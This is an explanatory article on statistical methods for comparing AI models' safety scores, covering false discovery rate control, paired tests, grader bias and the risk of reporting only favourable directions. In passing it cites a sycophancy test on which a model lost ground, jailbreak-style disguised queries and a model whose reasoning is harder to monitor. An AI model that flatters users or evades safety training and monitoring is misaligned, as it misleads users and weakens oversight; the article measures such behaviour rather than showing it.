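# Claiming that one AI model is safer than another across many evaluations: false discovery rate control and one-sided reporting

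## Many safety comparisons and the false discovery rate

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a safety report, often called a "system card", that compares the new model's scores with those of its predecessors on many kinds of harm, such as help with violent crime, hate speech or self-harm. Readers mostly want to know whether the new model is safer, and the summary tends to list the areas where it is. With dozens of scores, though, a few will favour the new model by luck. Statisticians therefore correct for the number of tests. One popular correction limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of wrong findings among all findings, averaged over imagined repetitions of the analysis. A problem arises when an analyst applies this correction to differences in both directions but the report includes only the differences in one direction.

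OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has a table of this kind, which scores how reliably each model's output stayed within policy on difficult prompts in nine harm categories. Compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the new model scored higher in two categories, lower in six and the same in one. Below the table, OpenAI wrote that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one, with statistically significant improvements on non-violent illicit activity and self-harm. The score for non-violent illicit activity rose from 0.923 to 1.000. The score for violence fell from 0.909 to 0.831, a slightly larger change, but OpenAI's summary doesn't mention it. The omission may be justified, because significance depends on the number of prompts and the spread of the scores as well as the size of the difference. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that most of the scores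 fell.

Scores also change between tables. In the later card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.993 on non-violent illicit behaviour instead of 0.923, which shrinks GPT-5.4's lead from 0.077 to 0.007. GPT-5.4's nine scores are identical in both tables, but in the second it beats GPT-5.2 in four categories and trails it in four. OpenAI notes that the values for older models come from their latest versions and that the evaluations vary somewhat. The second table therefore does not repeat the first test and cannot prove its finding wrong, but it gives some idea of how far an observed difference can shift.

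OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a broader claim, that Astra is "on par with or better than" its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations and stronger in all six categories for users under 18. Astra did worse on hateful requests that include images, though OpenAI describes the difference as not statistically significant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model lists gains in robustness, alignment and several other areas, and one loss: Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. So developers do sometimes report unfavorable results. These documents show how such comparisons are reported, but the FDR analysis below uses invented numbers.

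### P-values, directions and false positives

A *comparison* is one test of whether two models differ in safety on one benchmark or harm category. Its null hypothesis is usually that the two models are equally safe. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one in the data. A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the chance that it is at or below any number c is at most c (Hemerik 2026, *Multiple Testing*). So when two models are equally safe, an analyst who declares a difference whenever p is at most 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. This error is called a false positive, or false discovery.

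A one-sided test looks for a difference in one direction, such as "the new model is safer". A two-sided test looks for a difference in either direction, and its p-value is usually twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values. If the one-sided p-value for "safer" is 0.009 and the test statistic is continuous, the one-sided p-value for "less safe" is 0.991 and the two-sided p-value is 0.018. The two-sided test is the natural choice for a new model, which may have got worse as easily as better. Strictly, it tests only whether the models differ. The analyst then uses the sign of the observed difference to make a *directional claim* that one model is safer than the other.

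Hemerik stresses that when the p-value is above the cut-off, the analyst makes no claim. The analyst has not shown that the models are equally safe. A regression that is "not statistically significant" may be noise, or it may be real but tested with too few prompts to detect it.

A 5% risk of a false positive is acceptable for one comparison, but the risk adds up over many. If m comparisons are independent and there is no real difference in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40% for ten comparisons and more than 99% for a hundred. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for computing researchers, notes that twenty such tests produce about one false positive on average.

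### Three corrections on ten comparisons

A correction applies to a *family*, the set of comparisons that the analyst treats together. The older corrections limit the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error level by the number of comparisons and uses the result as the cut-off for every p-value. With ten comparisons and a level of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.005.

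Holm's method is as valid as Bonferroni's, keeps every finding that Bonferroni's keeps, and sometimes adds more. With ten comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its cut-off. Every comparison before that one counts as a finding. The cut-off can loosen after each finding because fewer null hypotheses remain that could be wrongly rejected. Both methods are valid however the comparisons depend on one another.

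Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different target, and the procedure that now bears their names (BH) is the standard way to reach it. The analyst first chooses a level q, here 0.05, and then does the following:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and number them 1 to m.
2. Give the i-th smallest the threshold i × q / m. With ten comparisons the thresholds run 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.050.
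3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare a difference for that comparison and for every comparison with a smaller p-value. If no p-value meets its threshold, declare nothing.

In this example, a developer compares a new model with an old one on ten harm categories. The p-values below are invented and two-sided. S marks a category where the new model looked safer in the data, and L marks one where it looked less safe.

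| Rank | p-value | Direction | BH threshold | Holm threshold | Finding under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | S | 0.005 | 0.0050 | BH, Holm, Bonferroni |
| 2 | 0.004 | S | 0.010 | 0.0056 | BH, Holm, Bonferroni |
| 3 | 0.012 | S | 0.015 | 0.0063 | BH |
| 4 | 0.018 | S | 0.020 | 0.0071 | BH |
| 5 | 0.024 | L | 0.025 | 0.0083 | BH |
| 6 | 0.045 | L | 0.030 | 0.0100 | none |
| 7 | 0.20 | S | 0.035 | 0.0125 | none |
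| 8 | 0.41 | L | 0.040 | 0.0167 | none |
| 9 | 0.63 | S | 0.045 | 0.0250 | none |
| 10 | 0.88 | L | 0.050 | 0.0500 | none |

Without correction, the analyst would declare six differences. Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.005 leaves two. Holm's method also leaves two, because the third p-value, 0.012, is above its threshold of 0.0063. BH leaves five, because the fifth p-value, 0.024, is just below its threshold of 0.025 and no later p-value meets its own threshold. Four of the five favour the new model and one goes against it.

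Because step 3 uses the *largest* rank that passes, a p-value can miss its own threshold and still count as a finding. If the third p-value had been 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would have missed its threshold of 0.015 but still counted, because the fifth p-value passed. Whether a result counts as a finding under BH therefore depends on the other p-values in the family.

The thresholds come from an estimate of the share of findings that are false. If the analyst used a single cut-off a for all m comparisons, luck alone would produce at most about a × m false positives. Dividing that by the number of findings at the cut-off gives a cautious estimate of the share that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the cut-off with the most findings for which this estimate stays at or below q. In the example, a cut-off of 0.024 gives 0.24 false positives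 among five findings, an estimate of 4.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.045 to include the sixth comparison would give 0.45 among six, or 7.5%, which is above q.

### What the 5% is a percentage of

The *false discovery proportion* is the share of wrong findings among all findings in one analysis, counted as zero if there are none. Nobody can observe it, because nobody knows which findings are wrong. With five findings, it can be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, but not 5%. The *false discovery rate*, which BH limits, is the expected value of that proportion, meaning its average over repetitions of the whole analysis with fresh data each time.

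The proportion of false findings in a single report can be much higher than the false discovery rate, which is an average over repetitions. Suppose a study is repeated a hundred times with five findings each time, and 75 of the repetitions contain no false findings while 25 contain exactly one. The average proportion is 25 × 20% / 100, or 5%, which meets a 5% target, yet one report in four includes a false finding. A general bound, which Hemerik sets as an exercise, gives the same figure. If the false discovery rate is at most q, the probability that the proportion is at least g is at most q/g, which is 25% for q = 0.05 and g = 0.20. "FDR controlled at 5%" therefore doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of the findings in a particular report are wrong.

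Benjamini and Hochberg explained why they controlled the average proportion of false findings rather than the proportion in each analysis. If no comparison in the family has a real difference (the complete null), every finding is false, so a single finding makes the proportion 100%. A procedure that ever produces findings therefore can't keep the proportion low in every analysis, but it can produce them rarely. Under the complete null, the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate, so BH at 0.05 produces any findings at all in at most 5% of analyses.

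When some differences are real, the false discovery rate can be lower than the family-wise error rate. For independent comparisons, the false discovery rate under BH is at most q times the share of comparisons with no real difference. If q is 5% and five of ten comparisons have no real difference, the limit is 2.5%. The bound also holds under some forms of positive dependence between p-values. Safety benchmarks that share prompts or graders can have dependent p-values, so analysts need to check whether the dependence takes one of these forms.

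### Why analysts choose FDR

Controlling the familywise error rate is a strict standard, so it misses more real differences. In a family of a hundred comparisons, Bonferroni's method compares the tenth smallest p-value with 0.0005, while BH compares it with 0.005. Benjamini and Hochberg ran simulations to measure how many of the real differences each method found. With 32 comparisons, all of them real differences of varying size, Bonferroni's method found 42% on average and BH found 65%. With four comparisons, two of them real differences, the figures were 62% and 70%. BH's advantage grew with the number of comparisons and with the number of real differences among them, so it helps most when an analyst expects the new model to differ from the old one on many evaluations, which is reasonable to expect after a major round of retraining.

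Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure (BH) with a trial of two drug treatments in 421 heart attack patients. In one family of fifteen comparisons of cardiac and other events, nine had p-values below 0.05. Only three, on allergic reactions and bleeding, were significant under Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0033. BH added a fourth, the reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the BH threshold of 0.013.

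They also argued that the familywise standard is unsuited to some decisions. It is appropriate when a doctor will choose one of several new treatments declared better than the existing one, because a single false finding can ruin the choice. But when one new treatment is compared with the existing one on many outcomes, the conclusion that it is better overall can still be correct despite a false finding or two. Comparing a new model with an old one on many harm categories is much more like the second case. However, a false claim of improvement in a category such as sexual content involving minors is serious by itself, regardless of the results in other categories.

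AI researchers already use both kinds of correction, and the choice can change what they report. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 36 pairs of benchmark scores for correlation across 16 models. For one of its new measures, three of the six correlations with existing benchmarks survived BH and none survived Holm's method. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing how language models treat people with particular combinations of attributes, planted known effects in test data and tried several corrections. Holm's method flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni's, while BH found more of the planted effects but a much larger share of its flags were wrong. The paper attributes this to BH's weaker guarantee. However, a working 5% limit on the false discovery rate should still leave most flags correct, so the underlying p-values may also have been faulty, and no correction for multiple testing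 can fix that.

When Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) described comparing a new treatment with a standard one, the null hypothesis for each outcome was that the new treatment is *no better*, so any finding already had a direction. In the ten comparisons above, the null hypothesis was that the models are equally safe, the correction covered both directions in one family, and the analyst added the S and L labels afterwards. In *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined this second arrangement in brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of points for increases and decreases together. They warned that controlling the false discovery rate across all the tests does not necessarily control it among the findings in one direction. They did not study AI models, but their warning plausibly applies to safety evaluations because both problems can involve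 many two-sided tests, one correction, and a report of the findings in one direction.

Suppose the developer's summary lists only the four categories where the new model came out safer, and truthfully states that the analysis controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. Is the rate still controlled at 5% among those four findings? And if a critic quotes only the one category where the new model came out less safe, is the rate controlled at 5% for that finding?

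## Turning a safety claim into a testable comparison

Whether the 5% limit holds for the four favourable findings depends partly on what each p-value tested. The ten p-values in the example were made up, but a real p-value comes from testing a claim about two models. Safety reports word such claims loosely, calling the new model "safer", "no worse" or "on par". Each wording needs its own test, and the developer should choose the wording before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick whichever one fits the data.

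### Safer, no worse or comparable

Suppose both models answer the same prompts and a grader marks every response safe or unsafe. Let d be the old model's true unsafe rate minus the new model's, so a positive d means the new model is safer. Claims that the new model is "no worse" or "comparable" also need a margin m, the largest difference the developer is willing to treat as unimportant.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Where the confidence interval for d must lie |
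|---|---|---|
| Safer | d ≤ 0 | entirely above 0 |
| No worse (non-inferiority) | d ≤ −m | entirely above −m |
| Comparable (equivalence) | d ≤ −m or d ≥ m | entirely between −m and m |

A developer that wrongly rejects the first null hypothesis makes a *directional error* by declaring the new model safer when it is equally safe or less safe. The two-sided tests in the ten-category example used a narrower null hypothesis, d = 0, which leaves out the possibility that the new model is less safe.

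A non-significant difference supports neither "no worse" nor "comparable". In an invented test of 200 prompts, only the old model fails on 7 and only the new model fails on 11. The two-sided p-value is 0.48. The 95% confidence interval for d, the old model's failure rate minus the new model's, runs from −6.1 to +2.1 percentage points, so the new model could plausibly fail on six more prompts in every hundred. Because the interval extends below −2, the test supports neither claim at a margin of 2 points.

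Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing it on a practical criterion instead of a round number. For safety, that probably means a separate margin for each category, since two extra failures per hundred matter far more for weapons advice than for rudeness. Few developers seem to set margins this way. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (a version that needs less memory or computation) performs as well as the original, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Those claims concern accuracy, but calling two models "on par" in a safety report is the same kind of claim.

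Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds (software that wraps a model in extra steps such as planning or delegation). Before testing, Gringras registered a margin of ±2 points within which scores would count as comparable. Two of the three scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but within the margin, so "less safe" and "comparable" were both correct. With 60,112 scored evaluations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Pooling also hid large differences between models. Under the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. A claim therefore needs to name the model and the category as well as the margin.

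### From paired responses to a p-value

When both models answer the same prompts, the analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version of McNemar's test, a method from 1947, for checking whether a model has got worse after compression. The same test can show an improvement. Here are invented results for 600 prompts:

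| | New model safe | New model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model safe** | 540 | 9 |
| **Old model unsafe** | 21 | 30 |

The old model fails on 51 prompts (8.5%) and the new one on 39 (6.5%), a difference of 2.0 points. On 570 prompts the models get the same mark, and those prompts give no information about which is safer. The other 30 are *discordant*: 21 favour the new model and 9 favour the old. If the models were equally safe, each discordant prompt would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-values follow from the probabilities for 30 tosses:

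- For "safer", the chance of 21 or more heads is 0.021.
- For "less safe", the chance of 21 or fewer heads is 0.992.
- The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of these, or 0.043.

The one-sided values add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the chance of exactly 21 heads.

An analyst who treated the results as two separate samples of 600 would get a two-sided p-value of about 0.19 and miss the difference. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 at typical rates for compressed models.

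The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests can decide the result. If the split had been 20 to 10, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.049 and the two-sided one 0.099. Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals*, point out that a balanced two-sided test at 0.05 is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 0.025. So if the models are equally safe, a two-sided test will wrongly find the new one safer at most 2.5% of the time. A developer that switches to a one-sided test at 0.05 after seeing the new model ahead doubles that risk.

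One argument for planning a one-sided test from the start comes from drug regulation and applies poorly to AI models. As Gillibert and colleagues recount it, neither a drug that is worse than placebo nor one that merely fails to beat it reaches the market, so only a false claim of benefit does damage. But a developer may well release an AI model that has failed to improve, and users then need to know if it got worse.

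Gillibert and colleagues also show that a significant result from some two-sided tests doesn't indicate which option is better. One statistical test used in medicine compares two whole curves of diagnostic accuracy, and it can be significant when the curves cross and neither measurement is better overall. Of 46 articles that applied it, 32 wrongly took a significant result as evidence that one measurement was better. A safety analyst who compared two models' whole distributions of harm-severity scores could make the same mistake. McNemar's test avoids it because its p-value depends on which model is safer on more of the discordant prompts.

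The number of prompts needed for an equivalence claim also depends on the discordant share. Singh multiplies that share by (1.645 + 0.842)² and divides by the squared margin. At 5% discordant and a margin of 2 points, this gives 773 prompts. If there is no true difference between the models, that many prompts give 80% power to show that one is no worse than the other. Singh describes this as the power of an equivalence test, but an equivalence test must rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions, so its power is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores 80% power and raises the requirement to 1,071 prompts. Halving the margin would quadruple the requirement.

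### Prompts that are variants of one another

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. But safety test sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one request. A model that refuses one rewording tends to refuse the rest, so six hundred such prompts provide less information than six hundred unrelated ones.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. The analyst scores each prompt +1 if it favours the new model, −1 if it favours the old and 0 if they agree, then subtracts the average score from each. The ordinary standard error squares each of these deviations separately, while the clustered version adds them up within each family and squares the totals. The squared totals are larger when the deviations within a family tend to have the same sign. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared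 Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the clustered standard error of a single model's score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary one, depending on the size of the families and how similar their members were.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a rougher correction to safety benchmarks. It multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the family size and ρ is the correlation within families. If the 600 prompts above were 60 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the variance would rise by a factor of 1.9 and the standard error would rise from 0.91 to 1.25 points. By the normal approximation, the two-sided p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.11, and the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The relevant correlation is between the prompt-by-prompt *differences*, which may be smaller than the correlation between scores because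 pairing already removes some of what a family has in common.

The same problem arises when a model is sampled several times on one prompt. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported the count by prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful.

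### Rare failures and near-perfect scores

Many safety scores are close to perfect, which leaves few discordant prompts. If there are five and all favour the new model, the one-sided p-value is 0.5^5, or 0.031, and the two-sided one is 0.0625. A two-sided test therefore cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than six discordant prompts, however different the models are. Meeting BH's first threshold in a family of a hundred comparisons, 0.0005, takes at least twelve with a two-sided test, even if all of them favour the same model.

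P-values can also take only certain values. With ten discordant prompts, a 9 to 1 split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.021 and an 8 to 2 split gives 0.109, with no possible value in between. At a threshold of 0.05, the false-positive risk is therefore only 2.1%. The test is still valid, but it misses more real differences than it would if that risk were actually 5%.

Near the ceiling, a regression is easier to detect than an improvement. If the old model fails on 4 of 500 prompts, at most four discordant prompts can favour the new model, so the one-sided p-value for "safer" can't fall below 0.0625 and the test can never establish an improvement. As many as 496 discordant prompts can favour the old model, so the test can still reveal a regression. On a set of that size, GPT-5.4's later lead of 0.007 over GPT-5.2 on illicit behaviour would come to three or four prompts.

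Published benchmarks run into these limits. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 538 plain risky queries in Chinese. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest unsafe rates, at 0.93% and 1.12%, or five and six unsafe responses.

Kaur calculated that a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has 22.6% power to detect the same fall. These figures treat the two models' results as separate samples. Pairing the results by prompt would reduce the number of prompts needed, but only to roughly 1,350 in the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails.

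Kaur separates comparing two models from bounding the unsafe rate of one model, which takes less data. If a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate is 0.57%. A developer with that result might do better to report the bound than to claim an improvement that the test had little chance of detecting.

### Whether a better score means a safer model

A significant result shows that the recorded scores differ by more than chance would explain. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examine when such a difference is evidence about safety. They focus on the attack success rate, the share of attempts to draw out harmful output that a grader counts as successful. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are accurate.

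They found that a well-known comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, violated the first condition. The 89% came from generating 392 responses per request and keeping the most harmful-looking one, while the 31% came from a single response per request. A request that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. A developer would make the same error if it gave the new model one attempt per prompt and took the old model's score from a report that allowed several. Gringras found that safety scores also depend on question format, usually moving by about 5 to 20 points when the same questions were switched between multiple choice and open-ended text.

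The prompts may also fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about politics from one study and judged that only one clearly called for an answer that OpenAI's policy forbade. A model that refused more of the other nine would score as safer but would mostly be less useful. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found a cruder flaw in a benchmark of photographs that models must label safe or unsafe. The unsafe photographs tended to be larger, and a rule based only on image size labeled 82.3% of the photographs correctly, matching or beating six of seven commercial models.

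Refusal rates can make the less safe model look safer, but they are an especially tempting shortcut because software can count refusals by matching phrases. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 refused more queries than DeepSeek-V3.2 (31.7% against 11.9%) but also gave unsafe responses more often (28.4% against 23.6%). The ranking by unsafe responses also depended on the type of query. Kimi's unsafe rate was lower on plain queries (1.9% against 3.4%) but higher on queries disguised to get past safety training (30.1% against 24.9%), which made up 94% of the set and so determined the overall ranking. Whether Kimi is less safe therefore depends on which users the claim is about.

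### Graders that favour one model

Most developers can't have people read every response, so they use another AI model or a classifier as the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the grader's errors affect the comparison. If a model's true unsafe rate is a, and the grader flags a share T of unsafe responses and a share F of safe ones, the model's expected score is T × a + F × (1 − a). In their example, two systems are both unsafe half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. This happens if the grader flags 76% of unsafe and 16% of safe responses from the first system, and 90% and 30% from the second. A fair comparison therefore needs a grader with the same T and F on both systems, not just the same accuracy.

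When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of a model's measured failure rate. Suppose two models are both unsafe 1% of the time and the grader catches every case, but it wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's safe responses and 2% of the other's. The second model's measured failure rate will be about 3%, twice that of the first.

The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders on the same responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3 to 520 requests under one type of attack. A human reader found 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's harmful, which is no clear difference. One classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which favours Llama-3, though the gap was not significant after correction. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which favours Llama-2, and that gap was significant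 after correction. The classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama-3. The moderation tool had flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human reader passed, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. One person made all the human labels, so they are a reference point and not the truth, but a refusal to help build a bomb is easy to label correctly.

Disagreement among several graders is a warning, as it was here, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI graders with 6,642 human labels and found that on some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Their accuracy also varied with the model under test. On responses to plain harmful requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model. These figures come from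 responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so they probably understate accuracy on ordinary output.

The grader may also have a connection to one of the models. *MUSE* (2026) compared two OpenAI models as graders on the same 190 items. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. The developers chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was itself one of the models under test. If one grader scored the old model and the other scored the new one, a gap that large would obscure most real differences between the models. Replacing a grader with its next version can also change the scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three graders score the same research proposals. One became more lenient, and another gave 93% of the proposals an identical score. The safe course is to have one version of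 one grader score both models' responses afresh.

A grader can still treat the two models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the grader against human labels separately for each model and reporting both sets of error rates. With good estimates of the grader's true positive rate T and false positive rate F, an analyst can recover the true rate as (score − F) / (T − F), which gives 0.5 for both systems in their example. The test has to account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

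Without such a check, correcting for multiple comparisons gives no protection. For example, an old and a new model might be tested on the same 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories and fail on exactly the same 100 prompts per category. If the grader catches 90% of the old model's failures and 70% of the new model's, and its misses are independent, a typical category will have 27 discordant prompts favouring the new model and 7 favouring the old, for a two-sided p-value of 0.0008. That is well below even Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.005, so most of the ten categories will wrongly show the new model as safer under any of the three corrections. Adding more prompts would only make the p-values smaller.

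## Why reporting one direction can break a valid two-sided analysis

A list of favourable findings can have a much higher error rate than reported, even with a fair grader and valid p-values. The developer in the ten-category example used *pooled two-sided BH*, applying a single correction to all the two-sided p-values and then reading off the directions.

### What the two-sided analysis guarantees

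The *directional FDR* is the false discovery rate when every directional error counts as a false finding, whichever model it favours. Its denominator is all findings in both directions. Guo and Romano (2016), in *On Stepwise Control of Directional Errors under Independence and Some Dependence*, call this rate "mixed" because it counts both declaring a direction where there is no difference and getting the direction of a real difference backwards.

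Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2005 that pooled two-sided BH keeps the directional FDR at or below q. Leung and Tran (2022), in *Adaptive Procedures for Directional False Discovery Rate Control*, restate the result with its assumptions. The comparisons must be independent, the test statistic must be symmetric around zero when the models are equally safe, and a larger true difference must make larger observed differences relatively more likely. Normally distributed test statistics meet the last two conditions. Independence is harder to satisfy, and *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the FDR under BH can exceed its target level when two-sided tests are correlated.

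The proof also shows why reporting one direction causes trouble. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (Fithian and Lei, 2020) sets out the standard argument for comparisons with no real difference, or ties. Suppose the two models tie on hate speech, one of 100 comparisons, and the other 99 p-values are held fixed. If hate speech is a finding, the total number of findings is some number R that depends only on those 99 p-values. Hate speech is a finding exactly when its p-value is at or below BH's threshold for rank R, which is R × q/100. Because the models tie, this happens with probability R × q/100, and the false finding then makes up 1/R of all findings. Multiplying the two cancels R, so hate speech adds q/100 to the false discovery rate whatever the other p-values are. Forty such ties add 40 × q/100, or 2% when q is 0.05.

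A similar calculation covers comparisons where the models really differ. A finding is then false only if luck makes the less safe model look much safer. Because only one of the two directions is wrong, the chance of a false finding is at most half of what it is for a tie, so each real difference adds at most q/200. The total is at most q, even if all 100 comparisons are ties.

### Why the guarantee does not pass to one direction

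The proof that Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) controls the false discovery rate relies on the number of findings, R, appearing in both the p-value cut-off and the denominator of the false discovery proportion. More findings loosen the cut-off, so an evaluation on which the models are equally safe is more likely to be reported as a difference, but each such error is also a smaller share of the findings. If most findings are in the "less safe" direction, someone who reads only the "safer" findings sees results selected with the same loose cut-off, but each error is a much larger share of what they read.

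This reader needs the *one-direction FDR*, the false discovery rate among only the findings that point one way. A tie is reported as "safer" with probability R × q/200, half the earlier figure, because chance is equally likely to favour either model. That error makes up 1/S of the list, where S is the number of "safer" findings, so the tie adds q/200 × R/S to the one-direction FDR. If half of the findings point each way, R/S is 2 and the tie adds q/100, as before. If only one finding in sixty is "safer", R/S is 60 and the tie adds thirty times as much.

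Adding up the ties gives a one-direction FDR of roughly half of q, times the share of comparisons that are ties, times R/S. For the ten harm categories, R was 5, with four findings of "safer" and one of "less safe". We don't know how many of the ten were ties, but in the worst case, where all of them were, the estimate is 0.025 × 5/4, or about 3%, for the developer's four "safer" findings and 0.025 × 5/1, or 12.5%, for the critic's one "less safe" finding. These estimates are crude because there are so few findings, but the developer's list is probably within the 5% limit and the critic's may well not be, although both come from the same valid analysis.

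One-sided reporting was less risky for the developer in that example because most of its findings were favourable. The *majority direction* is the direction in which most of the real differences lie, and the *minority direction* is the other. If a developer lists only improvements, the list is still reliable when improvements are the majority direction, but every entry can be wrong when they are the minority direction.

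### An example with 100 comparisons

In this invented example, a developer runs 100 independent comparisons between a new model and an old one. The models really differ on 60 of them, by enough that each p-value is practically zero. On the other 40, the models have no real difference.

BH at q = 0.05 is certain to keep the 60 real differences, so the threshold for the next rank is 61 × 0.05/100, or 0.0305. Each tie that falls below the threshold by luck raises it by another 0.0005. The threshold t settles at about the point where t = 0.05 × (60 + 40t)/100, which gives 0.031. On average, about 40 × 0.031 = 1.2 ties become findings, 0.6 in each direction.

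If all 100 comparisons were ties, the BH threshold for the smallest p-value would be only 0.0005, and BH would produce a "safer" finding in about 2.6% of analyses. The 60 real differences raise the threshold for the ties about sixtyfold, even though they contain no information about the ties.

The effect on the "safer" list depends on which way the 60 differences point.

If the new model is truly safer on the 60, the list has 60 true entries and an average of 0.6 false ones, so about 1% are false, well under the 5% the developer advertises.

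If the new model is truly less safe on the 60, it is not safer on any comparison, so every "safer" finding is false. About 46% of analyses produce at least one such finding (33% produce exactly one and 13% produce two or more). With 400 comparisons in the same proportions, about 92% do. The false discovery rate over both directions is 2% in either case, so the developer can truthfully say that it controlled that rate at 5%.

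The one-direction FDR in the bad case is also 46%, because the false discovery proportion is 100% in analyses with a "safer" finding and counts as zero in the rest. This average understates the problem for readers. A developer with no "safer" findings has no improvements to announce, so readers see only lists in which every finding is false.

Fewer than 60 regressions can also cause this. The next table varies the number of real regressions in a family of 100 comparisons. All the other comparisons are ties.

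| Real regressions | FDR over both directions | Chance of at least one false "safer" finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 4.75% | 14% |
| 20 | 4% | 35% |
| 40 | 3% | 47% |
| 60 | 2% | 46% |
| 80 | 1% | 34% |

Five real regressions raise the chance of a false improvement from 3% to 14%. The overall rate falls with each row of the table, so it doesn't show this increase. The chance of a false improvement eventually falls too, but only because fewer ties remain that could be mistaken for improvements.

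A few real improvements lower the false share of the "safer" list by adding correct entries to it. With 55 regressions, 5 improvements and 40 ties, about 9.5% of the list is false on average. With 50 regressions and 10 improvements, the average is 5.4%, and with more improvements it falls below 5%. So the average false share can exceed the 5% limit even when there are some real improvements, but only if regressions far outnumber them.

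A stricter level makes false "safer" findings less common, but it doesn't make a reported "safer" finding more trustworthy. With 60 regressions, 40 ties and no improvements, a "safer" finding appears in about 12% of analyses at q = 0.01 instead of 46%, but every such finding is still false.

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods don't have this weakness. As Winkler and colleagues explain, a method that limits the chance of even one false finding in a family also limits that chance in every part of the family. After 60 findings, Holm's threshold for the next p-value is 0.05/40, or 0.00125, compared with about 0.03 for BH. With Holm's method, a false "safer" finding appears in about 2.5% of analyses, though it would miss more real differences than BH if they were less obvious.

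### Who is misled, and in which case

When the new model is worse on most evaluations, the developer's list of improvements misleads people who rely on it. A company that runs a counselling service might switch to the new model because the report lists better handling of self-harm as an improvement, with a 5% error rate. In the 60-regression case, that improvement is noise, and the list omits 60 real regressions. The omission is probably the more serious fault, but the error rate adds to the problem by making the one favourable result look as reliable as the developer's whole analysis.

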